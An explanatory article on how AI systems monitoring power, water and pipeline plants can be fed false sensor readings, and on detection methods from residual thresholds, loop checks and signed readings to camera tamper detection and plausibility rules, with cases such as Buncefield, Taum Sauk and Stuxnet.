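# Detecting sensor tampering and implausible readings in AI monitoring of critical infrastructure

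## How sensor readings reach an AI system and how they go wrong

Power grids, waterworks and pipelines depend on sensors that measure quantities such as pressure, level, flow and voltage. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that take these measurements and control the physical process. Operators increasingly add AI to OT to spot failing equipment or recommend settings, and the AI depends on the readings it receives. A reading can be wrong because a sensor has aged or come loose, or because of tampering, which is any deliberate act that makes a reading differ from the true physical value, at the sensor or on the way from it. Methods for detecting tampering draw on instrument maintenance, control theory and computer security, and most test whether a reading is plausible given what else the plant's engineers know.

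Many plants run no such test. Joe Weiss, an engineer and columnist, wrote in *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (Control Global, 2024) that industry fully trusts sensor data by default, and that the tools that monitor OT networks treat the readings as correct.

### The path of a reading

A water tank might have a floor of 10 square metres, a gauge that measures the water level, and a flow meter on each of its two pipes. If water flows in at 60 cubic metres an hour and out at 48, the tank gains 12 cubic metres an hour, or 0.2 a minute, so the level rises by 2 centimetres a minute.

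A level gauge converts the level it measures into a number. According to *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, a sensor usually has a transducer that converts the physical quantity into a weak electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the signal, and an interface that sends the result on. A cable carries the result to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and operates pumps, valves or switches. If the level gets too high, the PLC can stop the inflow without human approval. The PLC also sends the level to a supervisory system, which gathers values from many controllers, shows them on the operators' screens and raises alarms. Finally, the reading goes to the historian, the database in which a plant stores its sensor readings over time.

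AI can sit at almost any point on this path. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies describe these positions in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They use the Purdue model, a common scheme that sorts a plant's equipment and networks into levels.

| Level | What sits there | Established and potential uses of AI |
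|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | No AI of its own in the examples; supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historian, site-wide systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
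| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office processes, joint analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive models are the main type of AI at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the plant has exported. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also want human oversight and a way to return to conventional automation wherever AI takes part in control.

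A model's place on the path limits the information available to it. A model inside the PLC gets the reading almost directly from the gauge, while one that queries the historian gets a number that has passed through every device in between, without the original electrical signal. Weiss describes a large factory where engineers collected the raw sensor currents on a separate network and used machine learning to compare them with the values on the operators' displays. More than half of the sensors were dead or out of calibration, and the supervisory system had not identified the problem. Weiss does not name the factory, and its share of bad sensors is surely not typical, but the case shows how little information about a sensor's condition may reach the operators' screens.

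### Where a reading becomes false

Sensors can give wrong readings because of ordinary faults, without an attacker. They can drift, meaning that their error grows slowly, or stick at one value. At Buncefield, an English fuel depot, a tank gauge stuck in December 2005 and kept showing a constant level while petrol rose in the tank. A separate high-level switch, which should have sounded the final alarm and shut off the flow, also failed. Petrol spilled from the roof vents, and the explosion and fire injured more than 40 people. In the example tank, a stuck gauge's reading would fall behind the water level by 2 centimetres every minute.

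A working sensor can give a false reading if it moves out of position. At the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri, the conduit that held the level sensors came loose from the dam. The sensors shifted and read too low, so the pumps kept running until the upper reservoir overflowed and collapsed in December 2005. Staff had found the loose conduit ten weeks earlier. Worn fastenings caused this failure, but someone could produce the same false reading by deliberately loosening the conduit.

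Obstruction cuts a sensor off from the quantity it measures, as when dirt or a cover blocks a camera lens, or the pipe connecting a pressure gauge to the water clogs. The reading then freezes, disappears or reflects the obstacle instead. Jamming also prevents usable measurements, but it does so without physical contact, by overwhelming the sensor with noise. Operators have a fair chance of noticing a missing value.

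Spoofing, which feeds a sensor or its receiver a false signal or value, is harder to notice. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness to the physics of sensor materials, which respond to more than the one quantity and range the sensor was designed to measure. Strong light can push an optical sensor to its maximum output, and sound of the right pitch can register as movement in a motion sensor. The output can look like a legitimate measurement, and software that watches for intruders won't detect the attack because nobody has broken into a computer. It is less clear how often this could work against a real plant, since many of the demonstrations took place in laboratories and the survey cites studies that doubt their practicality elsewhere.

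Further along, anyone who controls a device on the path can alter the number in transit. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) models this as a bias that the attacker adds to the true measurement. Its example comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore whose recorded attacks are a common test set. A false tank level there can keep a pump running until the tank is empty and the pump burns out. A change before the PLC gives the controller a false value, while a change between the PLC and the screen leaves the controller with the true value and misleads only the people and programs above it. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), attackers manipulated displayed data this way at US infrastructure sites in 2026.

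A replay attack replaces current sensor readings with old, normal ones. Each replayed value was accurate when it was recorded and has realistic noise, so no single value looks odd.

### Residuals, thresholds and alarms

Suppose the gauge in the example tank reads 150 centimetres at noon, and the flows imply that it should read 160 at five past twelve. If it then reads 159, noise or a slight error in a flow meter would explain the gap. If it reads 151, something is wrong. The residual is the gap between a reading and the value a model predicted for it, here 1 centimetre in the first case and 9 in the second.

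*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) gives the general form of physics-based attack detection. A model predicts the next measurement ŷ from earlier readings and, if available, the controller's commands to the equipment. The detector subtracts the prediction from the actual reading y and, in the simplest version, raises an alarm when the absolute residual |y − ŷ| reaches a threshold τ.

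A detector with a threshold of 3 centimetres can err in two ways. It can raise a false alarm if a worker draws water through a hose that bypasses the flow meters, because the gauge then correctly reports a level lower than predicted. It can also miss a false reading if someone shifts the reading by 2 centimetres, because the residual stays under the threshold. A lower threshold would catch the 2-centimetre shift but cause more false alarms.

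False alarms add up quickly. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings or time windows on which it raises an alarm. A detector that tests the level once a minute runs 1,440 tests a day, so with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand it will raise more than 500 false alarms a year, at a plant where tampering may never occur. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

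### Why a fault and an attack look alike

A large residual shows that the reading and the prediction disagree, but it does not identify the cause. If a controller signals the intake valve to open and the level fails to rise, the fault may be in the controller, the valve or the gauge. Urbina and colleagues write that the anomaly can come from "an attack or a faulty device". The reading may also be correct, because the valve never opened. A gauge that stays at 151 centimetres produces the same readings whether its float has jammed or an intruder is holding the value there.

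*On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out that an attacker can imitate a fault. A crew that mistakes the attack for a fault will replace a working gauge and leave the intruder in the network. If the crew instead mistakes a jammed float for an attack, it will search for an intruder while the water keeps rising.

Engineers have studied fault detection for more than four decades, but they designed it for random failures and accidents. Random failure rarely makes two gauges wrong by the same amount at the same moment, but an attacker who controls both can do so deliberately. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) similarly notes that duplicate sensors help to separate faults from attacks as long as the attacker has not reached all of them.

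One way to tell faults from cyberattacks is to look beyond physical measurements. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) argues that earlier methods fell short because they relied on physical laws and measurements alone. Its semi-automatic method matches events in computer logs with events in the equipment, for small energy sources connected to the grid. The five case studies, which include false data injection and ordinary system faults, show that the method can work but are too few to establish how often it does.

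Experts have disagreed about what caused abnormal readings in real cases. On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, radiation monitors around the Chernobyl plant reported dose rates from three to 600 times the normal level. Nuclear authorities and news outlets attributed this to radioactive dust that military vehicles had stirred up. Weiss's Control Global column reports a later analysis that used physical constraints and data from a second monitoring network to rule out real radioactivity with high confidence. The analysis suggested data manipulation but did not prove who or what produced the readings.

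Counts of such events are rare. In Control Global's *Not solving the right problem*, Weiss reports that his proprietary repository of control-system incidents includes more than 250 in water and wastewater between 1994 and 2026. Over 35 percent involved sensor problems, and about 25 percent involved malicious activity. In many cases the PLCs worked as designed but acted on wrong measurements. Outsiders cannot check the repository. Weiss counts any event in which electronic process information became untrustworthy as a "cyber incident", whatever the cause, so the repository includes many events that other databases leave out. He also does not say how many of the sensor problems were malicious, but if only a quarter of all the incidents were, a plant that treats every bad reading as an attack will usually be wrong.

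### Stuxnet

The best-known case of false readings in an industrial plant is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010 and linked to Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that it aimed to reprogram programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and hide the changes from the operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) is the fullest account of how Stuxnet hid its changes. Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, found two separate attacks on the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning tubes that enrich the uranium gas.

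Stuxnet's earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before the attack began, the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, which it then played in a loop during the attack. The plant's legitimate control program kept running, but it received this recording instead of live readings. In 2013 Langner wrote that the loop would also have reached the control-room screens and made operation look normal. In a later account, OTbase's *The Stuxnet Story*, he wrote that the loop was meant mainly to fool the control program and only secondarily to fool people.

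The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It suspended the legitimate program and contained no replay, although many retellings say it did. Any display that took its speed values from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Meanwhile the rotors sped up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute, and in another run slowed almost to a standstill. Langner thinks that staff in the hall could have heard the difference if they took off their ear protection.

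Ordinary breakdowns also helped hide the sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who said that up to ten percent of the plant's centrifuges broke each year in normal use. The extent of the damage from the sabotage remains uncertain. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected, and that the plant's troubles in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

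### Confident answers to false data

The control program at Natanz worked correctly, but its inputs were false. A trained model would do no better in the same position. It learns from examples that pair readings with outcomes. If engineers took those examples from a data historian they trusted, and nobody labeled the cases where the gauge reading differed from the actual water level, the model has no category for a false reading. Its confidence score measures how clearly the input matches a learned pattern, assuming the input is true. Replayed readings from normal operation match very well, so the model can report "normal" with high confidence while the tank overflows.

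Strange inputs do not reliably lower a classifier's confidence score. A classifier that must divide 100 percent between "normal", "worn pump" and "leak" will still do this when a gauge is stuck at an impossible value, and it may assign nearly the full 100 percent to one answer.

The training data may also be wrong. A model trained on data from the factory with the dead and miscalibrated sensors would have learned to treat their errors as normal. A plant also changes after training, which CISA lists as a cause of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy on data unlike the training set. If the operator of the example tank installs a larger inlet pump and the level rises by 3 centimetres a minute, a model that learned to expect 2 will flag an accurate gauge as faulty.

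More elaborate systems have the same problem to a lesser degree. Xiao and colleagues examined feedback control, combining several sensors, and AI-based perception, and found that none of them fully protects against false signals at the sensor. A level reading of 151 centimetres can only be checked against outside evidence, such as the condition of the gauge or the readings of the two flow meters.

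## Signs of tampering at the sensor itself

Operators can detect when someone opens the level gauge's housing, cuts its cable or knocks it sideways, without having to judge whether a reading of 151 centimetres is plausible. The hardware for this is often cheap, but it rarely identifies who was responsible, since technicians open housings too. It also misses tampering that leaves the instrument untouched.

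### Housings and mountings

An enclosure switch is a small contact behind the cover of an instrument or cabinet. Opening the cover releases the contact, and the device sends an alarm or records the time. Electricity meters often have one because a customer who opens the meter may be able to lower the bill. A seal is a cheaper option, usually a numbered tag or a wire through the cover screws that breaks when someone opens the cover. Seals raise no alarm, so a broken one at a remote pumping station may go unnoticed for months until an inspector visits. Inspectors also have to check the number, since an intruder can fit a new seal.

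Neither device detects interference that leaves the cover shut, such as applying heat near a temperature probe or closing the valve on the pipe to a pressure gauge. Routine maintenance, warped doors and corroded contacts can all set off enclosure switches, so it helps to compare each alarm with the work schedule. If no work was scheduled at that cabinet, the alarm warrants a site visit. An alarm during a scheduled calibration probably doesn't, although an insider could tamper with the sensor during that time.

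A tilt sensor detects a change in an instrument's angle. It usually contains an accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration, including the pull of gravity. When the instrument is upright, gravity pulls only along the chip's vertical axis. If the instrument leans by 10 degrees, the sideways part of the pull rises from zero to about 17 percent of gravity, which even a cheap chip can measure. A tilt sensor on the conduit at Taum Sauk might have revealed the loose fastenings if the conduit leaned as it came away from the dam.

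A tilt sensor that relies on gravity cannot detect an instrument turning about a vertical axis, because the direction of gravity relative to the instrument stays the same. It therefore misses a camera being swung sideways on its pole. Pumps, wind and passing lorries can also shake the sensor enough to trigger it, so engineers often require the change in tilt to last a few seconds. This filters out the shaking but also ignores a short knock.

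### Wiring and the 4 to 20 milliamp loop

Many industrial instruments report their measurement as an electric current through a pair of wires, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the range to 20 at the top. If the example tank's gauge covers 0 to 400 centimetres, each centimetre adds 0.04 milliamps, and a level of 150 centimetres produces 10 milliamps. Because an empty tank still produces 4 milliamps, it looks different from a broken wire, which produces none.

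NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, recommends treating currents from 3.8 to 20.5 milliamps as measurements. An instrument that detects its own fault sets its current to 3.6 milliamps or lower, or to 21 or higher. Someone still has to program the PLC to recognise these fault currents. If the program only converts current into level, a cut wire produces a reading of minus 100 centimetres. A program that rounds negative levels up to zero would show an empty tank, and might start the inlet pump.

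The loop check misses every false current inside the valid band. A float jammed at 151 centimetres produces a normal-looking 10.04 milliamps, as would a device connected in the gauge's place. Moisture in a junction box can also let current leak between the wires, and a leak of 0.2 milliamps would raise the reading by 5 centimetres while the current stayed within the band. An out-of-band current can also have innocent causes, including loose terminals, a failing power supply and a technician unplugging the instrument.

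On/off switches need a different arrangement. If a float switch stays closed at normal levels and opens when the water gets too high, a short circuit in the cable would look like a normal level. Supervised wiring solves this with two resistors at the switch end of the cable, for example 1,000 ohms in series with the contact and another 1,000 across it. The control panel then measures 1,000 ohms when the switch is closed and 2,000 when it is open. A short circuit brings the resistance close to zero, while a cut cable leaves no path for the current.

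A wiring check that measures resistance can raise a false alarm if water gets into the cable or a joint corrodes. Someone could defeat the check by fitting a resistor of the right value closer to the panel. The check also doesn't test whether the switch can move. At Buncefield, the high-level switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The padlock was missing, so the switch could not respond to the rising petrol, but a wiring check would probably have found nothing wrong.

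### Quality flags

A digital instrument can send a quality flag with each value. OPC UA, a common standard for moving data between plant systems, labels each value good, uncertain or bad and adds a code for the reason. IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, has markers for values that are old, inaccurate or entered by hand. The idea dates back to at least 1993, when a design for a "self-validating sensor" attached a validity status and diagnostics to every measurement (cited in Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026, *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*).

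Quality flags catch problems that the instrument's own diagnostics cover, such as failed electronics or a disconnected probe. A bad flag is decent evidence of a problem, although restarts, calibrations and slow networks also produce bad flags. A good flag is weak evidence that the reading is true, because the diagnostics usually can't detect a jammed float or an instrument that has shifted on its mounting. Anyone who has taken over a device on the data path can also normally set the flag to good while changing the value.

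Flags also get lost. A converter between two protocols may drop them, or an engineer may export only times and values from the historian to train a model. This matters most when a link fails, because many systems keep showing the last good value and change only the flag. A model that receives only the value gets what looks like a steady water level. With the flag, it could at least withhold its recommendation.

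### Noise and manufacturing variations

Every sensor adds a little noise. If the water stays at 150 centimetres, a gauge may report 150.1 and then 149.9. The size and rhythm of these wobbles differ between gauges, even of the same model. Software can learn a gauge's pattern by subtracting the smooth trend from its readings and measuring what remains. If someone swaps the gauge, or a program starts sending invented values, the pattern will probably change.

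The noise fingerprint won't change if someone manipulates what the gauge measures, because the same electronics still produce the reading. Replayed readings also contain the genuine noise. Ageing, temperature or a new filter setting in the gauge can cause false alarms. Many data historians save space by storing a value only when it differs from the last stored value by more than a set amount, which removes most of the noise. A model that draws its data from such a historian may have no fingerprint to check.

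A second kind of fingerprint uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can deliberately reproduce. Two chips of the same design therefore respond differently to the same input, called a challenge. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (Oun, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a PUF-based check designed for a water tank's level sensor.

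The PUF has 18 inverters, simple circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Each inverter switches slightly differently. For a given challenge, the system measures the distortion in each switching curve and compares it with a stored average, which gives one bit per inverter and an 18-bit response. During an enrolment period, when the operator assumes that the sensor is healthy, the system stores pairs of tank levels and responses, but only when the level is within 2 units of a multiple of 20, from 0 to 300. Later, when the level enters one of these windows, the system reports a failure if the current pair is not among those stored. The windows cover only about a fifth of the range, and between them the system repeats its previous result without checking a new response.

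The system also checks how much its readings vary over time. It keeps a short queue of recent readings, subtracts the lowest from the highest, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the largest difference found during enrolment.

Oun and colleagues ran the simulated tank normally for 5.18 hours. Of 286,281 readings, 72 (0.025 percent) caused false alarms, all from the fingerprint check. They occurred in five of the eleven half-hour periods, with 13 to 16 in each. The system took about 15 readings a second, so if the false alarms in each period were consecutive, an operator would see roughly one alarm an hour, lasting about a second. An operator could tolerate this rate from one sensor, but it would be tiresome with hundreds.

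They then added sudden spikes, readings stuck at the top or bottom of the scale, and a hardware trojan. The trojan was a hidden circuit in the sensor that subtracted a constant from the level reading after an hour. It activated three times, and one activation made the tank overflow. The system caught every event, but every alarm came from the time check, while the fingerprint result stayed normal. A simple limit on how fast the level may change would probably have worked as well, and a trojan that built up its error slowly might have passed both checks.

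The fingerprint unit was also simulated. It used stored inverter curves and took the level from the PLC's memory, so it never measured anything about a physical sensor. The experiment shows how a PUF check could fit into a control system and how often this version disturbs normal operation. It does not show whether a real PUF check can recognise a substituted sensor.

### Signed readings

A digital signature protects a reading on its way from the instrument to the program that uses it. The instrument uses a secret key to compute a short code from the value, the time and a running counter. When the receiver checks the code, it won't match if anyone has changed the value along the way, for example from 160 to 151. The counter exposes a replayed message, because the receiver has already accepted one with that number. A physical unclonable function (PUF) can produce the key when the instrument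 needs it, so the key isn't stored where a thief could read it.

A digital signature proves who sent a value, but not that the value is correct. If a gauge's float jams at 151 centimetres, the gauge will keep sending that reading with a valid signature. Signatures would not have caught the false readings at Buncefield or Taum Sauk, because the instruments themselves produced them.

A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before the reading was signed. A gauge on an ordinary 4 to 20 milliamp loop sends only a current, so the first device that can sign is often the PLC or a gateway, and the signature does not cover the cable from the gauge. At Natanz the malware ran on the controller, so signatures could have exposed the 21-second loop only if the sensors had signed their own readings and a separate device had checked them.

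Routine administrative problems can also make a signature check fail. A certificate may expire, or a technician may replace a gauge and forget to register the new key. Clocks can drift too far apart, and a clock that takes its time from satellites can be spoofed. A plant that rejects every reading with a failed signature could therefore lose monitoring of a tank that is working normally because of an administrative lapse.

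### How software detects a covered, blurred or turned camera

A fixed camera offers far more to check than a level gauge, because walls, pipes and fence posts should appear in the same place in every frame. Mantini and Shah (2023), in *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection*, describe most detection methods with one formula:

R = D(T(Iₜ), F(Iᵣ))

T extracts a feature from the current image Iₜ, such as the number of edges. F calculates the expected feature from reference images Iᵣ of the normal view. D measures the distance between the two, which is the residual R. The software reports tampering when R exceeds a threshold.

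In a normal camera view, brightness ranges from dark shadows to bright sky. Covering the lens confines most pixels to a narrow part of that range. Software can measure this clustering directly or calculate the image's entropy, which falls as pixel values become less varied. Dust and growing leaves can also cover a lens.

Defocusing a camera may not change the image's overall brightness, so the software measures edge sharpness. Where a white pipe crosses a dark wall, brightness in a sharp image might jump from 40 to 200 between neighbouring pixels, on a scale of 0 to 255. In a blurred image the same rise might be spread over ten pixels, and a detector that counts only large jumps would find no edge. Some cameras lose focus without tampering, because their autofocus fails when they switch between day and night mode.

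A turned camera can produce an image as bright and sharp as before. Software can detect the turn by picking out distinctive points in an earlier image, such as the corners of a window, and looking for them in the new one. If they have all shifted together, the camera has probably moved. A person or a strong wind could have turned it.

Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Poster*, combined these measures for an outdoor camera that takes occasional still pictures. Their rules need only eight reference images, which show the scene at different times of day and in different weather. The software first counts the landmarks that match between the new image and a reference. If too few match, it measures sharpness to identify a blurred lens, and then the spread of brightness to identify a blocked one. If enough match, it calculates the rotation and reports a turn only if it exceeds 50 degrees,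 so a camera could turn by 30 degrees, lose its view of a gate and still pass as normal.

The rules correctly classified 90.5 percent of 1,200 test images, half of which showed tampering. Based on the published precision and recall, the rules wrongly flagged about 58 of the 600 normal images. At that rate, a camera that took a picture every ten minutes would raise about 14 false alarms a day. A neural network reached 99.75 percent, but it needed 2,400 training images, half of them abnormal. If the operator moves the camera, someone has to collect a new training set, including new examples of tampering.

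A single number can cover all three kinds of tampering. Lee, Lee and Lim (2015), in *Unified Camera Tamper Detection Based on Edge and Object Information*, called theirs the edge disappearance rate. The software builds a background image from many frames, so that people and cars fade out of it. It then marks the edges in the background and in the current frame and calculates:

edge disappearance rate = 1 − (background edge pixels still present ÷ all background edge pixels)

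If the background has six edge pixels and three of them remain, the rate is 0.5. The software compares the rate with its running average and raises an alarm when the difference stays above a threshold for a few frames. The threshold depends on how many edges the scene has.

The reference has to follow slow changes such as the movement of the sun, but if the software keeps blending in new frames after someone covers the lens, the covered view gradually becomes the normal one and the alarm stops. Lee and colleagues lock the alarm once tampering has lasted 600 frames, or 20 seconds, so that only an operator can clear it. The rule-based camera monitor built by Ma and colleagues keeps every frame that raises an alarm out of the reference. In their test, the alarm for a long-lasting cover continued with this rule and stopped without it.

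### Night, rain and passing vehicles

A bus that stops in front of the camera hides much of the background and replaces its edges with different ones. Lee and colleagues therefore exclude moving objects from the calculation, but only up to a certain size, because the software may also register a covered lens as one very large object. Swaying trees and ripples on water cause similar but smaller disturbances.

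Camera tampering is harder to detect at night, when the image has fewer edges to compare and more noise. Lee and colleagues' method missed a covered lens in a dark scene filmed by a camera without an infrared mode. Across their short test sequences, 98 percent of daytime alarms were correct, against 93 percent at night. Sudden changes of light can also cause false alarms. Ma and colleagues' monitor raised false alarms on 46 of 60 sequences with rapid brightening. Adding a rule that briefly ignores such jumps cut that number to 13 and removed all 14 false alarms in 60 sequences that switched between day and night.

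Rain can look like deliberate defocusing. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016) lists fog and water droplets among the causes of a blurred view. The camera maker Tapo warns in *How to troubleshoot Smart Camera Tampering Detection issues* that raindrops, reflections and smudges on a window can cause its software to falsely report a blocked lens.

Waiting before raising an alarm reduces false alarms from brief disturbances, but it can also cause real tampering to be missed. According to Senstar's *Camera Tampering*, a manual for a commercial surveillance product, the software starts comparing frames with an earlier one when about 25 percent of the scene changes, and reports an obstruction only if the change lasts for a minimum time. A passing lorry will therefore not trigger it, though a parked one might. In Mantini and Shah's *Camera Tampering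 Detection using Generative Reference Model and Deep Learned Features* (2019), taking a majority vote over three frames lowered their neural network's false-alarm rate from 11.5 to 3.0 percent, but also lowered its detection rate from 99 to 92 percent.

A detector that works well in one scene may do poorly in another. Lee and colleagues recorded one false alarm in 51 hours of video without tampering, 48 of them outdoors. In Mantini and Shah's 2019 comparison, an earlier edge-based method by members of Lee's group flagged 97.7 percent of normal frames. The earlier method did not remove moving objects, but a difference this large still suggests that a plant should test a detector on its own cameras before relying on it.

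### Results on a public camera dataset

The most useful public test is the University of Houston's *UHCTD*, a set of video from two outdoor surveillance cameras. *rSVDdpd* (2021), which used it to test a method of computing backgrounds, reports that it contains more than 288 hours recorded over six days. The footage is real, but its makers simulated the tampering (covering, blurring and movement) with image-processing software.

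Single image features are only modestly good at detecting tampering in this collection. Mantini and Shah's survey compared ten of them on a day of its video. The best one for detecting a covered lens, a difference in entropy, caught 37 percent of the covered frames and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the normal ones. Ma and colleagues compared more complete methods on four days of video.

| Method | Camera tested | Tampered frames detected | Normal frames flagged |
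|---|---|---|---|
| Published AlexNet networks | A | 86–88% | 28–29% |
| ResNet-18, retrained on camera A | A | 89% | 5% |
| ResNet-18, retrained on camera A, false alarms limited to 5% | B | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness distribution alone | A and B | 67–90% | 57–78% |
| Edge sharpness alone | A and B | 36–49% | 44–53% |
| Ma and colleagues' fixed rules | A and B | 2–3% | 4–5% |

The retrained network did well on new days from its own camera, but on the other camera no threshold within the false-alarm limit detected any tampering. Attarha and colleagues' near-perfect network may have the same weakness, because they had not yet tested it at several locations. Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate is high for video. Camera A records about three frames a second, so at that rate the software would flag about 13,000 normal frames a day. Many of these would merge into longer alarms, but an operator would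 still have plenty to check.

Ma and colleagues' rules did poorly because they cover only a narrow set of cases. The rule for a covered lens requires sharpness to fall below 45 percent of the reference and average brightness to shift by 20 to 45 levels out of 255. Only nine of the 192 covering events fell within the rules' limits, and the software detected six of those. It detected 24 of all 576 tampering events. In a separate test on nine hours of video without tampering, it raised no false alarms, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of nearly eight a day.

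The rules and the features in the table both handle a turned camera poorly. Ma and colleagues also tried matching landmarks, which detected all six clips with a shifted view but raised a false alarm on three of six normal clips. They point out that no public dataset shows people physically tampering with cameras in continuous video. In real tampering, paint runs and hands shake the camera, so detection rates at a plant could be higher or lower than these.

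### Fouled and blocked instruments

Dirt affects other instruments much as it affects a lens. Slime on the window of a turbidity sensor, which measures how cloudy water is, can block or scatter the sensor's light and make clean water look cloudy. A film of bacteria on an oxygen probe uses up oxygen before it reaches the sensing surface, so the reading is too low.

Maintenance crews can measure how much dirt affects a sensor by comparing readings from before and after cleaning. If turbidity drops from 2.1 to 1.4 units and the water has not changed, dirt accounted for 0.7 units of the first reading. Some sensors have automatic wipers and can repeat this comparison every hour. A wiper does not help if someone has put a bag over the probe, and a sudden change in the water during cleaning can look like fouling.

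A pressure gauge often connects to the process through a thin tube, which sediment can plug. Pressure in a working plant constantly fluctuates because of pumps and turbulence, and a plug reduces the fluctuations that reach the gauge, even if the average reading still looks right. Some pressure instruments measure the normal amount of fluctuation and set a warning flag when it drops. Flow meters that compare the pressure at two points need a different rule, because much of the fluctuation reaches both tubes and cancels out. A plug in one tube can therefore make the signal noisier, while plugs in both make it quieter.

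The flicker also fades when an operator stops the pump, so the instrument needs a signal showing whether the pump is running. A partial blockage may leave enough flicker to pass the check. Deliberately closing a valve on the tube has the same effect on the signal as sediment, so a technician has to inspect the tube to find the cause.

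## Checks on single readings and on duplicate sensors

A plausibility check tests whether a reading is possible, given known limits, other sensors or physical laws. The simplest checks use the readings of one sensor, need no extra hardware and take a line or two of PLC code each. They can catch an altered reading that falls outside the natural range of the process, even when the actual value, such as the water level in a tank, stays within it. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, a common excuse for leaving out these checks is that a PLC's inputs come from a physical process and so must stay within its natural range.

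### Rules for a single sensor

Tide gauges need the same checks as tank gauges. U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of Water Level Data* (2021), from the US government's ocean observing programme, describes eleven tests for gauges in oceans and lakes. The table adapts some of them to the example tank, assuming the gauge reports once a minute and the controller normally keeps the level between 100 and 300 centimetres.

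| Check | Rule | How to choose the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Reject a level below 0 or above 400 cm; warn below 100 or above 300 | The gauge's span, then the normal operating band |
| Rate of change | Reject a rise of more than 10 cm or a fall of more than 8 cm in a minute | Pipe capacity divided by floor area, plus a little for noise |
| Frozen value | Warn after five equal readings while a pump is changing the level | The longest run of equal readings in normal operation |
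| Too little noise | Warn if an hour's readings scatter around their trend by less than a third of the usual amount | Several weeks of normal readings |
| Too much noise | Warn if they scatter by more than three times the usual amount | The same weeks, including the roughest hours |
| Stale timestamp | Reject a reading more than 2 minutes old | Reporting interval plus the longest normal delay |
| Missing update | Raise an alarm if nothing arrives for 3 minutes | Well below the time the tank needs to overflow |

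The range rule has two sets of limits because a level of 450 centimetres is impossible for this gauge, while 320 is only unusual. Similarly, U.S. IOOS flags readings outside the sensor's span as "fail" and those outside a narrower band that the operator chooses as "suspect". The narrower band can change with the season. A waterworks could vary it by the hour, since towns draw more water in the morning than at night.

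The rate limit is based on the capacity of the pipes. If the inlet delivers at most 60 cubic metres an hour, the level in a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres can rise by at most 10 centimetres a minute, even with the outlet shut. A reading that jumps from 150 to 180 centimetres within a minute is therefore almost certainly false, and the PLC rejects it.

If nobody can calculate a physical limit, the operator has to estimate one from data. One formula in the tide-gauge manual flags any change between two readings that exceeds three standard deviations of the levels from the past 25 hours. This formula would be useless for the tank. If the level moves evenly between 100 and 300 centimetres during the day, its standard deviation is about 58 centimetres, so the formula would allow a jump of more than 170 centimetres.

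The programmer also has to decide what happens after a rejection. U.S. IOOS points out that a failed rate test does not show which of the two readings is bad. If the gauge stays at 180 and the PLC allows 10 centimetres of change for every minute since the last accepted reading, the PLC will accept the false value after three minutes. If the allowance doesn't grow, the PLC may keep rejecting true readings after a brief fault, because the water level has changed since the last accepted reading. It is safer to accept new readings only after someone has checked the gauge.

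A spike test compares each reading with the average of the readings immediately before and after it. For readings of 150, 180 and 152 centimetres, that average is 151, so the middle reading differs from it by 29. The manual's example fails any reading that differs by more than 20 centimetres. The test has to wait for the next reading. This delay hardly matters when a model is forecasting maintenance, but it may be too long for a PLC that has to stop a pump.

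A frozen level reading is easy to detect but may be correct, because a tank's level also stays constant when inflow equals outflow. Knowing which pumps are running helps to tell a false reading from a true one. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes a recorded attack on the SWaT water treatment testbed that held a level reading at 700 millimetres while a pump drew water out for 20 minutes. The pump should have lowered the level unless the inlet was replacing the water just as fast.

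At the Buncefield fuel depot, an alarm that sounded when the tank's level reading stayed constant while fuel was flowing in could have given staff about two hours' warning. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), petrol was entering the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour when the gauge stopped moving at about 3 a.m., and the tank should have been full by 5.20. However, the gauge had already stuck at least 14 times in the previous three months or so, so staff might have treated another alarm as routine.

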